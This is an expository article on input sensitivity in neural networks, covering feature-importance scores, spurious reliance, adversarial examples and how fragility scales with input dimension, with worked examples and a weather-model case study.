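# Input Sensitivity in High-Dimensional Neural Networks: Spurious Feature Importance and Fragility Under Small Changes

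## What it means for a network to depend on an input

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers, its inputs, into a prediction. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions fit a set of examples. Many networks take a large number of inputs. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel, and a medical model may take hundreds of measurements per patient. Input sensitivity is how much a network's output changes when its inputs change.

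A network must be somewhat sensitive to its inputs, since an output that never changed would predict nothing. Sensitivity is a problem when the output changes sharply after an input change too small to matter, or when it depends heavily on inputs that carry no reliable information. A network can have either fault and still do well on test data, the examples that developers hold back from training to check it. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) illustrates the first fault with a picture of a panda. Adding noise too faint for a person to see changes the network's answer from "panda" to "wombat". Possible causes of these faults include the large number of inputs, randomness in training, too few examples, training on simulated data, and inputs that are missing when the network is used.

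### Slopes at a point

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, write a model as a function $f$ of $d$ inputs, $x_1$ to $x_d$, where each input is one feature, such as a patient's age. The input gradient at a given point is a list of $d$ slopes, each the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. Researchers also compute it for the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is.

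The slopes of a linear function, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, are its weights, which are the same at every input. A network's slopes vary with the input, as they do for the simple function $f = x_1x_2$. At the point (0, 5), its gradient is (5, 0), so a small change in $x_1$ alone affects the output and a small change in $x_2$ alone does not. At (5, 0), the gradient is (0, 5) and the roles are reversed. Any statement about a network's gradient therefore has to specify the point where the gradient is taken.

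A network with several outputs has one such list of slopes for each output, and the Jacobian is the table with these lists as its rows. For a network that sorts 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits into ten classes, the Jacobian has 10 rows and 784 columns. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) measures the Jacobian's size by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This size gives the network's typical response to random noise, provided the noise is small enough that the slopes stay nearly constant. Suppose each input receives a small, independent random nudge with mean zero and variance $\epsilon$. The squared change in the output contains products of nudges to different inputs, which average to zero, and squares of single nudges, which average to $\epsilon$. The average squared change is therefore $\epsilon$ times the sum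 of the squared slopes.

### How large a change is, and which way it points

Two common measures of a change to many inputs are the largest change to any single input and the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the measure. Moving 100 inputs by 0.01 each and moving one input by 0.1 both give a Euclidean length of 0.1, but the largest single change is 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

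*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a practical reason for measuring a change to an image by the largest change in any one pixel. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to a change smaller than that in every pixel.

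The effect of an input change depends on its direction as well as its size. A random perturbation is a small change in a randomly drawn direction. A worst-case perturbation is the change, within a fixed size limit, that moves the output or the loss most. For a linear function whose inputs may each move by at most $\epsilon$, the worst-case perturbation raises every input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every input with a negative weight by $\epsilon$, so the output rises by $\epsilon(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|)$. Goodfellow and colleagues apply the same method to networks, using the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. For networks the method is approximate, because the gradient may change as the inputs move.

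Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, look for the shortest perturbation that changes the label a network assigns to an example. If the perturbation can point in any direction, its length is the distance from the example to the boundary between two classes. In a single random direction, the perturbation usually has to be much longer to change the label, and the difference grows with the number of input dimensions. A network that passes a test with random noise can therefore still fail badly on worst-case perturbations.

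*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input altered so slightly that its correct label stays the same, but enough that the network's answer changes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines it similarly, as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one. The definition requires the correct label to stay the same because some small changes should alter the network's answer, such as a few strokes that turn a handwritten 3 into an 8.

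Adversarial training uses inputs with worst-case perturbations so that the network learns to withstand them. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) describes it as lowering the worst loss in a ball around each training example, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss only at the example itself. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial inputs without adversarial training and 17.9% with it. Training with random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

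### Scores for how much an input matters

Feature importance is a score for how much a network relies on an input, either for one prediction or on average across many predictions. Four kinds of score are common.

The gradient score is the size of the slope at a given example. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses it to rank pixels, on the reasoning that a small change to a pixel with a steep slope changes the class score a lot.

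Permutation importance measures how much the error rises when one input's values are shuffled among the examples, which breaks that input's link to everything else. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express it as the ratio of the error after shuffling to the error before, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that the error doubles.

A removal score compares the model with and without the input. Since most networks cannot run with an input missing, the analyst has to replace it with a neutral value, average over plausible values, or train a new model without it.

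*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted the Shapley value from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the network's output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. In practice, software fills in the inputs not yet added with draws from a background dataset (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026).

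These categories overlap. Covert and colleagues, for example, count permutation and Shapley scores as forms of removal too, and fit 26 published methods into one scheme.

Gradient scores and the usual Shapley values are local, meaning that they concern one prediction. Permutation importance is global and describes the model's behaviour over a whole population. According to *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), most global scores are averages of local ones. Analysts usually average the absolute values, because an input with a slope of +3 on half the examples and −3 on the other half has an average slope of zero even though every prediction depends on it.

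All of these scores describe the model, but it is easy to mistake them for descriptions of the world. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that, in the linear case with a fixed training set, an input that has no bearing on the target but is correlated with inputs that do keeps a non-zero permutation score even with unlimited test data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) finds the problem serious for flexible models such as networks. Shuffling creates combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, and the score then reflects how the model behaves on those combinations.

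### When reliance is spurious

An input has spurious importance when training leads a network to rely on it in a way that the true relationship does not justify. This differs from spurious correlation, which is a property of data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of photographs in which the background correlates with the kind of bird, with water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds. That correlation exists whether or not anyone trains a network on the photographs. The paper calls a network's use of the background a shortcut.

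Definitions of spurious correlation differ. Statisticians call any non-causal correlation spurious, and *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) starts from that usage. This definition includes some dependable associations. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. The moon affects both, so shifting the tide would not change the light, but the association is stable and could be used for prediction. For studying fragility, a narrower definition is more useful, in which a spurious correlation is a real association in the training population that does not hold elsewhere.

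A spurious correlation can cause spurious importance, but spurious importance can also arise without one. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) splits each training example into a core part and a part that is independent of the label. It then blanks out the core and tests whether the model's output still follows the example's label. It can, because the model may have memorised the example along with its uninformative part. The proofs cover two simplified models of networks, so they show that the mechanism exists, but not how large its effect is in any particular network.

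Inaccuracy is different from spurious importance. A network that relies on the right instruments in the right proportions, but forecasts every day's temperature two degrees too low, is inaccurate and has no spurious importance. A network with only two inputs can be perfectly accurate while relying heavily on the wrong one.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose a model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are equal in every training example, like readings from two thermometers in the same room, and the target is that same value. A linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which equals $(w_1 + w_2)x_1$ on this data, so any pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly. For example, the pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (50, −49) give the same prediction on every training example.

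If $x_1$ rises by 0.1 and $x_2$ stays fixed, the outputs change by 0.1, 0 and 5. The table also shows the changes when both inputs rise together, along with two importance scores, assuming the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Output change, only $x_1$ raised by 0.1 | Output change, both raised by 0.1 | Rise in mean squared error after shuffling $x_1$ | Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the point (1, 1), inputs treated as independent |
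|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 and 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| (50, −49) | 5 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 50 and −49 |

The Shapley column uses Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent inputs, which multiplies the weight by the input's distance from its mean. Their basic definition instead infers an absent input from the present ones. Here each input determines the other exactly, so each gets a value of ½ under all three pairs of weights. Removing an input and retraining also fails to distinguish the pairs of weights. When either input is dropped, the retrained model performs just as well using the other, so both inputs score zero. Scores that keep the inputs equal measure how much information each one carries. Finding out what a given model does when the inputs differ requires a score that breaks the equality.

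Statisticians call inputs collinear when they are so strongly correlated that the data barely determine how to divide weight among them. Hoerl and Kennard (1970) warned in *Ridge Regression* that when inputs overlap, least-squares weights are likely to be "unsatisfactory, if not incorrect". In *Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables*, Tsao notes that with perfect correlation the data contain no information about the individual weights, only about their sum. Individual weights can also be hard to estimate when the correlation is strong but imperfect. In Tsao's simulation with 12 observations and two inputs correlated at 0.90, the estimated weight on one input had a variance of 2.16 over 1,000 repetitions, while a weighted average of the two weights had a variance of 0.026.

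Raising $x_1$ while lowering $x_2$ is an off-data direction, a direction in input space along which the training examples vary little or not at all. Training does not constrain the slope in that direction. The weights (50, −49) were chosen to be extreme, and a penalty on large weights would rule them out. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows that such a penalty gives identical inputs identical weights, which here means close to ½ each and a response of about 0.05 to the same nudge. This even split is safe but not necessarily correct, because if the target depends only on $x_1$, half of the weight is still on $x_2$. Tsao therefore treats the missing information as a problem for all regression methods.

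Without a penalty, the pair a network ends up with can depend on the training seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit network with five seeds and got test error rates of 0.77% four times and 0.83% once. The five networks may still have used the pixels differently, despite their similar error rates.

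In use, the two inputs can differ for ordinary reasons. One thermometer may drift. The training data may have come from a simulator that copied one temperature into both inputs, whereas real instruments differ slightly. This is a small example of the simulation gap, the difference between the distributions of simulated training data and real observations. Or $x_2$ may be missing, and the operator may use imputation, replacing the missing input with a substitute value. If the substitute is the average, 0, and $x_1$ is 1, the three models output 1, 0 and 50.

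Developers usually draw test examples from the same source as the training examples, so $x_1$ equals $x_2$ there too, and (1, 0), (0, 1) and (50, −49) all have zero error, however large the test set is. Computing the input gradient would distinguish them, as would testing a single example in which the two inputs differ. But in a network with thousands of inputs, nobody knows beforehand which ones to vary separately.

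## Why many tiny changes add up in a high-dimensional input

A network with thousands of inputs can respond strongly even when each one changes by a negligible amount, because the small effects add up. The total depends on whether these effects push the output in the same direction or partly cancel. A single linear neuron, whose output is $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, shows both cases.

### One neuron with many inputs

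With a limit of $\epsilon$ per input, the worst-case perturbation matches the signs of the weights and raises the output by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. How that sum grows with $d$ depends on the size of the weights. Before training, developers usually draw them at random with mean zero and a variance proportional to $1/d$, which stops the output from growing as inputs are added. For normally distributed weights with variance exactly $1/d$, the average absolute weight is $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. Adding up $d$ of them gives

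$$\epsilon(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|) \approx \epsilon\, d\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} = \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}.$$

If every input moves by the same $\epsilon$ but a coin toss decides each sign, most of the contributions cancel. The average squared shift is $\epsilon^2$ times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is about 1, so the shift is typically about $\epsilon$ in size, however many inputs there are.

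The table shows the calculation for $\epsilon = 0.01$, assuming independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Each input therefore moves by 1% of its standard deviation. The neuron is assumed to assign one of two classes according to the sign of its output.

| Number of inputs | Image of this size | Worst-case shift | Typical shift, random signs | Examples that change class, worst case | Examples that change class, random signs |
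|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 28 by 28 pixels, grey | 0.22 | 0.01 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3,072 | 32 by 32 pixels, colour | 0.44 | 0.01 | 34% | 0.3% |
| 196,608 | 256 by 256 pixels, colour | 3.5 | 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

The output has a typical size of 1, so a shift of 3.5 reverses almost any decision. The two kinds of perturbation change each input by the same amount and differ only in their signs. Random signs match the signs of the weights on about half the inputs. With 3,072 inputs, the chance that they match on more than 55% is below one in ten million, so trying many random perturbations does not help much.

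The growth in the worst-case column also depends on how the perturbation is limited. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ gives a Euclidean length of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so a fixed limit per input allows longer perturbations as $d$ grows, and the worst case gets worse. With a fixed Euclidean length $r$ instead, the worst-case shift stays at about $r$ and the typical random shift shrinks to about $r/\sqrt{d}$. Under both limits, the ratio of the worst-case shift to the typical random shift grows as $\sqrt{d}$. Some apparently conflicting results about dimension are due to this choice of limit.

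### From the linear argument to a theorem about deep networks

The idea that small changes add up goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues. Earlier explanations had attributed adversarial examples to the highly non-linear behaviour of neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear model with enough inputs also has adversarial examples, and that this explains why softmax regression, a simple classifier with no hidden layers, is vulnerable too. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding a message inside something innocuous), because a linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are far stronger. Tanay and Griffin's 2016 paper, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described the linear explanation as generally accepted but proposed a different one.

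Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that typical weights shrink as $1/\sqrt{d}$ when inputs are added, so the worst-case shift grows as $\sqrt{d}$. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected it to grow in proportion to $d$, which would require the average weight to stay the same size. Going from 3,072 inputs to 196,608 multiplies $d$ by 64 but the worst-case shift only by 8, as in the table. For the shift not to grow, the average slope would have to shrink as fast as $1/d$.

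The main result of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extends this from one neuron to deep networks at initialization, meaning before any training. Their networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The proof assumes that

- the neurons form layers, and each ReLU is switched off half the time, independently of the weights;
- every weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron;
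- weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.

Standard initialization guarantees the conditions on the weights, and the assumption about ReLUs is usually a good approximation.

In the proof, the slope of an output with respect to an input is a sum over the paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are on, and zero otherwise. Squaring the slope and averaging over the random weights leaves only the squares of single paths, because the products of two different paths average to zero. Each step along a path multiplies the average square by the weight's variance, which is 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs, and by the one-half chance that the ReLU is on, which cancels the 2.

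In a network with 3,072 inputs and hidden layers of 500 and 100 neurons, each input reaches the output by 500 × 100 = 50,000 paths. Each path contributes 1/(3,072 × 500 × 100) to the average squared slope, so the total is 1/3,072, which does not depend on the widths of the hidden layers. Adding more layers would not change the result, because each new layer multiplies the number of paths by its width and divides each path's contribution by the same number.

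A similar argument applies to convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. Imagine walking backwards from the output, choosing an incoming connection at random at each step. The probability of ending at a given input equals the average squared slope for that input, and these probabilities sum to 1 because the walk must end at some input. If all $d$ inputs are in equivalent positions, as they nearly are in a convolutional network except at the image's edges, each has an average squared slope of $1/d$. The sum of the absolute slopes then grows as $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the network's depth or width.

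The theorem does not cover some architectures. Average pooling, which replaces a block of $n$ neurons with their mean, shrinks the gradients because it uses fixed weights of $1/n$ where random ones would be about $1/\sqrt{n}$. In theory, if a network reduced its images only by average pooling, its vulnerability would not depend on $d$. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks of each kind, those with average pooling were less vulnerable, but by less than the theory predicted, because training had increased their gradients about tenfold. The theorem also leaves out residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expected the same principle to apply. Starting with smaller weights would not solve the problem, because the signal would then fade from layer to layer and a deep network could not learn.

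### Networks with random weights

The theorem concerns networks before training, so it shows that the sensitivity can arise without any learning. A random network's answers are not expected to be correct, so an adversarial example here is a small input change that switches the output from one class to another. For the single random neuron, the output is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the Euclidean length of the input, and moving the input a distance $r$ in the direction of the weights changes the output by about $r$. A perturbation of roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length is therefore enough to switch the class. This is 1.8% of the length for 3,072 inputs and 0.2% for 196,608.

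The theorem suggests the same scale for deep random networks, whose gradient also has a Euclidean length that does not depend on $d$. It does not prove that the class changes at that scale, since it gives the slope at one point and the slope may change as the input moves away from that point. It also does not cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer independent.

### Testing the square-root rule on trained networks

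Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first tested whether gradients predict vulnerability, which they define as the share of examples whose classification an allowed perturbation can change. They trained networks with various penalties and forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, then searched for perturbations of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. Networks with larger average gradients were more vulnerable, and the relation was nearly the same whatever the training method. Large gradients thus account for much of these networks' vulnerability.

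*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) seems to contradict the linear explanation. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and if the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. The study found many pieces between the two, significantly more than in random directions, and concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. The two images do not lie on a single piece, but the number of pieces between them is weak evidence of how much the slope changes from one to the next. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured this change more directly. In their networks for 256-pixel images, the gradient at an image was on average about half as large as the gradient between the image and its perturbed version. The slope at the image therefore understates the damage, and calculations based on it are better for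 predicting how vulnerability grows than for predicting its exact size.

To test the effect of dimension, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information. The networks had the same number of parameters at every size, and their filters were stretched to cover a similar part of the picture. The perturbations were smaller this time, at 0.08% of the pixel range. After training, the sum of the absolute slopes still grew as $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on unaltered test images was the same at all four sizes, so measuring it would not have revealed the increase in vulnerability.

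A network could in principle avoid this increase in sensitivity. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels per edge turns each pixel into 64 copies, and a network that gave each copy 1/64 of the original pixel's slope would be no more sensitive than before. But the copies are always equal in the training images, so those images determine only the total slope across the copies, not how the network divides it.

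Artificial copies are a special case, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the test with about 80,000 photographs in 12 classes from ImageNet, a large image collection. This time they shrank the images from 256 pixels per edge. Vulnerability depended on dimension in much the same way.

After about 50 passes through the enlarged data, the gradients on training images shrank steadily and stopped depending on dimension, even without any special penalty. On test images, the gradients kept growing and still scaled as $\sqrt{d}$. One proposed explanation is that away from the training examples, a network tends to fall back to the steep gradients it had at initialization. A developer who measures sensitivity only on training images will therefore underestimate it. Long training also increased vulnerability. It rose sharply during the last gains in test accuracy, and stopping when the test loss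 was lowest reduced it.

### Penalizing the slopes

The obvious remedy is to make the sum of the absolute slopes smaller, and adversarial training does roughly that. Suppose a developer trains on each example twice, once as it is and once with its worst-case perturbation, and averages the two losses. For a small limit $\epsilon$ per input, the perturbation raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of its absolute slopes. The average is then

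$$L + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1}\right| + \dots + \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_d}\right|\right),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss. In other words, training on perturbed examples amounts to penalizing the very sum that grows with dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the two methods gave almost the same results.

On the enlarged images, stronger adversarial training weakened the link between dimension and vulnerability until it disappeared. Accuracy barely fell until the training was about strong enough to nearly remove the link. At that point, the balance between accuracy and vulnerability was the same for every image size, as if the networks had learned to shrink the images back to 32 pixels. On ImageNet, adversarial training at full resolution gave a better balance than training on shrunken images, so reducing resolution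 is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

These experiments used small networks from 2019, and later work on adversarial training has gone well beyond them. The experiments show that fragility tends to grow with input dimension under ordinary training, but that this tendency can be changed. They do not show whether some data make fragility unavoidable. Proofs that it is unavoidable usually assume that data are spread evenly through the input space, which is not true of images.

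### Why random noise misses the problem

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how much better CIFAR-10 networks withstand random noise than worst-case changes. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes, and the networks labelled 94% of test images correctly on average. Moving each correctly labelled image along the loss gradient changed the answer for at least about 70% of images in every pair. The successful changes had an average Euclidean length of 0.35 to 1.5, depending on the pair, or about 0.6% to 2.7% of the pixel range per colour value.

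They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each image whose class a worst-case perturbation had changed. Even when the random perturbations were five times as long as the worst-case one, typically fewer than 5% of the images changed class under any of the 2,000. Adding noise during training barely reduced the share of vulnerable images, and large amounts of noise lowered accuracy considerably.

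Sutton and colleagues explain this with a geometric model in which the examples of each class fill a ball of radius 1. The centres of the two balls are only 0.1 apart, so the balls overlap across almost their whole width. The classifier is a flat boundary halfway between the centres. In two or three dimensions it would make many mistakes, but in 10,000 dimensions it is almost perfect, because along any one direction nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its centre. Along the line between the two centres, most points are within a few hundredths of their own ball's centre, and the boundary is 0.05 away, so they fall on the correct side.

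This also puts almost every point about 0.05 from the boundary. If the points are spread evenly through the balls, the formulas of Sutton and colleagues imply that fewer than two points in a million are misclassified, and that a worst-case perturbation of length 0.1 can move all but about two in a million across the boundary. A random perturbation of length up to 0.1 changes the class with a probability of at most about 3 in 100,000, because it is almost parallel to the boundary.

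In this model, a perturbation that pushes one point well across the boundary will usually push other points of the same class across too. This can happen without steep slopes because the examples lie close to the boundary, so it is a different cause of fragility from the one Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe. Random perturbations rarely reveal this fragility only because there is a small gap between the classes. In a variant where two half-balls touched with no gap, random perturbations caused a noticeable number of errors, and the number changed little with dimension.

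Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, proves how safe random noise can be. Take a neuron whose boundary lies at distance $a$ from the input, and a random perturbation of Euclidean length $r$. If $r$ is smaller than $a$, the class cannot change. If $r$ is larger, the perturbation crosses the boundary only when it falls within a cap on the sphere of radius $r$ around the input, and the cap's share of the sphere shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. For a fully connected ReLU network with $n$ units in total, the probability that the class stays the same is at least

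$$1 - n\,e^{-a^2d/(2r^2)},$$

where $a$ is now the distance to the nearest point at which any unit switches on or off or the class changes. The bound depends on the number of units but not on their arrangement in layers.

For a network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 units, the bound is 99.8% when $a$ is a tenth of $r$. When $a$ is a twentieth of $r$, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. In practice $a$ may well be small, because a network with many units has many switching points and most of them do not change the class. The theorem does not cover convolutional networks.

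Kůrková's conclusion that deep ReLU networks are well suited to high-dimensional data follows from the bound for random noise of a fixed Euclidean length. If each input may instead move by a fixed $\epsilon$, then $r = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$ and $d$ cancels out of the exponent, so extra inputs no longer help unless $a$ also grows. The bound does not cover worst-case perturbations. If the class boundary is closer than $r$, some change of length $r$ crosses it, even if a random change is very unlikely to.

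### Weather forecasts with millions of inputs

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) tests a much larger system, Google's weather model GenCast. GenCast takes the two most recent states of the global atmosphere, predicts the next one, and repeats the process to forecast further ahead. In the version tested, a single state contains more than 5 million values, such as temperatures and wind speeds at 65,160 grid points. For a linear neuron with random weights and 5 million inputs, the worst-case shift in output would be about 1,800 times the typical random one. GenCast is far from linear, but it has so many inputs that small changes could still add up.

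Imgrund and colleagues measured their changes against the uncertainty already in weather data, which is the usual gap between a short-range forecast and the final estimate of the atmosphere's state. They limited the standard deviation of their changes to 0.25% of the standard deviation of that gap. They then tried to make GenCast predict extreme weather two days ahead in 100 populated places, at randomly chosen times in 2022. They counted weather as extreme if its departure from the seasonal norm would rank in the top 1% of yearly maxima.

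| Forecast variable | Average change size needed for a false extreme | Average shift in the forecast at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, averaged over 12 hours | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain over 12 hours | below 0.05% | 221 mm |

The wind shift alone is comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. GenCast includes randomness in its forecasts, but the researchers took the median of five runs, so the false extremes were not flukes of a single run. Altered inputs could also hide real events, as when the forecast for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 no longer had the storm reaching New Orleans. A statistical test for extra noise in the data would have caught at most about 3% of the false extremes, even if the tester knew the normal noise level exactly.

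The paper's abstract refers to changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but in the experiments that figure describes the size of the changes, not the share of values changed. The practical risk is less certain than the model's sensitivity. Imgrund and colleagues had full access to the model's weights and altered the finished grid of values, whereas an outsider could tamper only with the raw observations that feed into it. The outsider would also have to keep tampering, because forecasters issue new predictions at every step.

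The study also did not compare GenCast with an otherwise similar model that had fewer inputs, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did for images, so it does not show how much of the sensitivity comes from the number of inputs. Some of it may come from the atmosphere, where small disturbances can grow over two days, or from the way GenCast feeds each prediction into the next.

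## Whether high-dimensional data makes fragility unavoidable

Adversarial training can remove the link between image size and vulnerability, at least for enlarged copies of small photographs. Several theorems from 2018 nevertheless appear to show that no training method can make a classifier safe when it has many inputs. They share an argument with three steps:

1. The data spread over a high-dimensional space, and no class sits in a tiny part of it.
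2. In such a space, nearly all points lie close to any region that holds a substantial share of them. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.
3. Every classifier creates such a region, made up either of the inputs it gets wrong or of the inputs it assigns to other classes. Nearly every input is therefore a short step from a wrong answer.

The second step is a proven fact about many distributions, and the third follows from it. Most of the doubt concerns the first step.

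### Concentration of measure

Suppose one hemisphere of a sphere of radius 1 is painted red. On an ordinary globe, about 55% of the surface is red or within 0.1 of the red hemisphere. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, at most one point in seven million is farther away than that. A point's distance from the edge of the red hemisphere depends on only one of its coordinates. The squares of all 3,072 coordinates sum to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.018, and the distance is rarely more than a few hundredths.

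The red region can also have any other shape. Of all regions that cover half the sphere, the half-sphere gains the least area when it expands by a given distance, so a scattered region has even more of the remaining points within that distance. Theorems built on this fact apply to any network because they do not depend on the shape of its decision boundary.

### Three theorems

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) apply the argument to the points a classifier gets wrong in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their classifier has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They prove that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about $z/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability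 equal to the error rate. With 500 inputs and an error rate of 1%, $z$ is 2.33 and the bound is about 0.10. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

One of their ReLU networks, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no mistakes on 20 million test points. A search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. This fits the theorem, since even an error rate of one in ten million limits the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.23.

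The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one, a simpler network that squares its hidden values. It learned to separate the spheres perfectly from the same amount of data and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, it still made no mistakes on the test points but did have adversarial examples. In this task, fragility depended on the amount of training data and the choice of network as well as on dimension.

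*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the result to any distribution with concentration of measure and any classifier with some error. The proof expands the error region twice, first to at least half of all inputs and then to nearly all of them.

If the inputs are independent and a classifier gets 1% of examples wrong, a bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues take from earlier mathematics implies that small changes can make it get at least 99% wrong. With 3,072 inputs, this requires changing at most 169 of them, or 5.5%. With 196,608 inputs, changing 0.7% is enough. But neighbouring pixels are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real images have the concentration of measure needed for such a result.

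Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, remove the need for errors. They consider inputs in the unit cube, where every pixel lies between 0 and 1, and use the region that the classifier assigns to other classes. The theorem applies to any class whose label covers at most half of the cube. It also assumes a cap $U$ on how densely the class's examples can cluster, where $U = 1$ means that they spread evenly over the whole cube. For a random example of that class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or changes its answer after some change of Euclidean length at most $r$ is at least

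$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}.$$

The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) correct in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

With $U = 1$ and $r = 1$, the bound is 99.3%. Two random points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions are typically about 22.6 apart, so a change of length 1 is small. Spread evenly across the pixel values, it moves each one by 1.8% of its range.

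The theorem covers perfect classifiers only because it counts any change in the classifier's answer, whether or not the new answer is wrong. A perfect classifier's answer changes only when the correct label does, so the altered input is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. To conclude that the new answer is wrong, one must also assume that such a small change never alters the correct label.

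The result also depends on measuring changes by Euclidean length. If a classifier checks only whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5, and no pixel may change by more than 0.03, an attacker can change its answer on only 6% of evenly spread inputs, however many other pixels there are. So no theorem of this kind can guarantee fragility under a small fixed limit per pixel.

### How the guarantee fails

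With $U = e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and $r = 1$, the bound falls to about −150, so it guarantees nothing. A class with this $U$ need not be compact. With 3,072 inputs, $U$ reaches $e^{10}$ if each pixel value spreads evenly over only 99.7% of its range.

A class like this is hardly safer than before. If the other classes occupy the same slightly smaller cube, the theorem applies inside it and gives almost the same result. In the original cube, raising $r$ to 2 restores a guarantee of 99.4%. The guarantee generally begins once $r$ exceeds about $\sqrt{\ln U/\pi}$. It becomes useless when $\ln U$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs, because $r$ must then be comparable to the distance between unrelated images.

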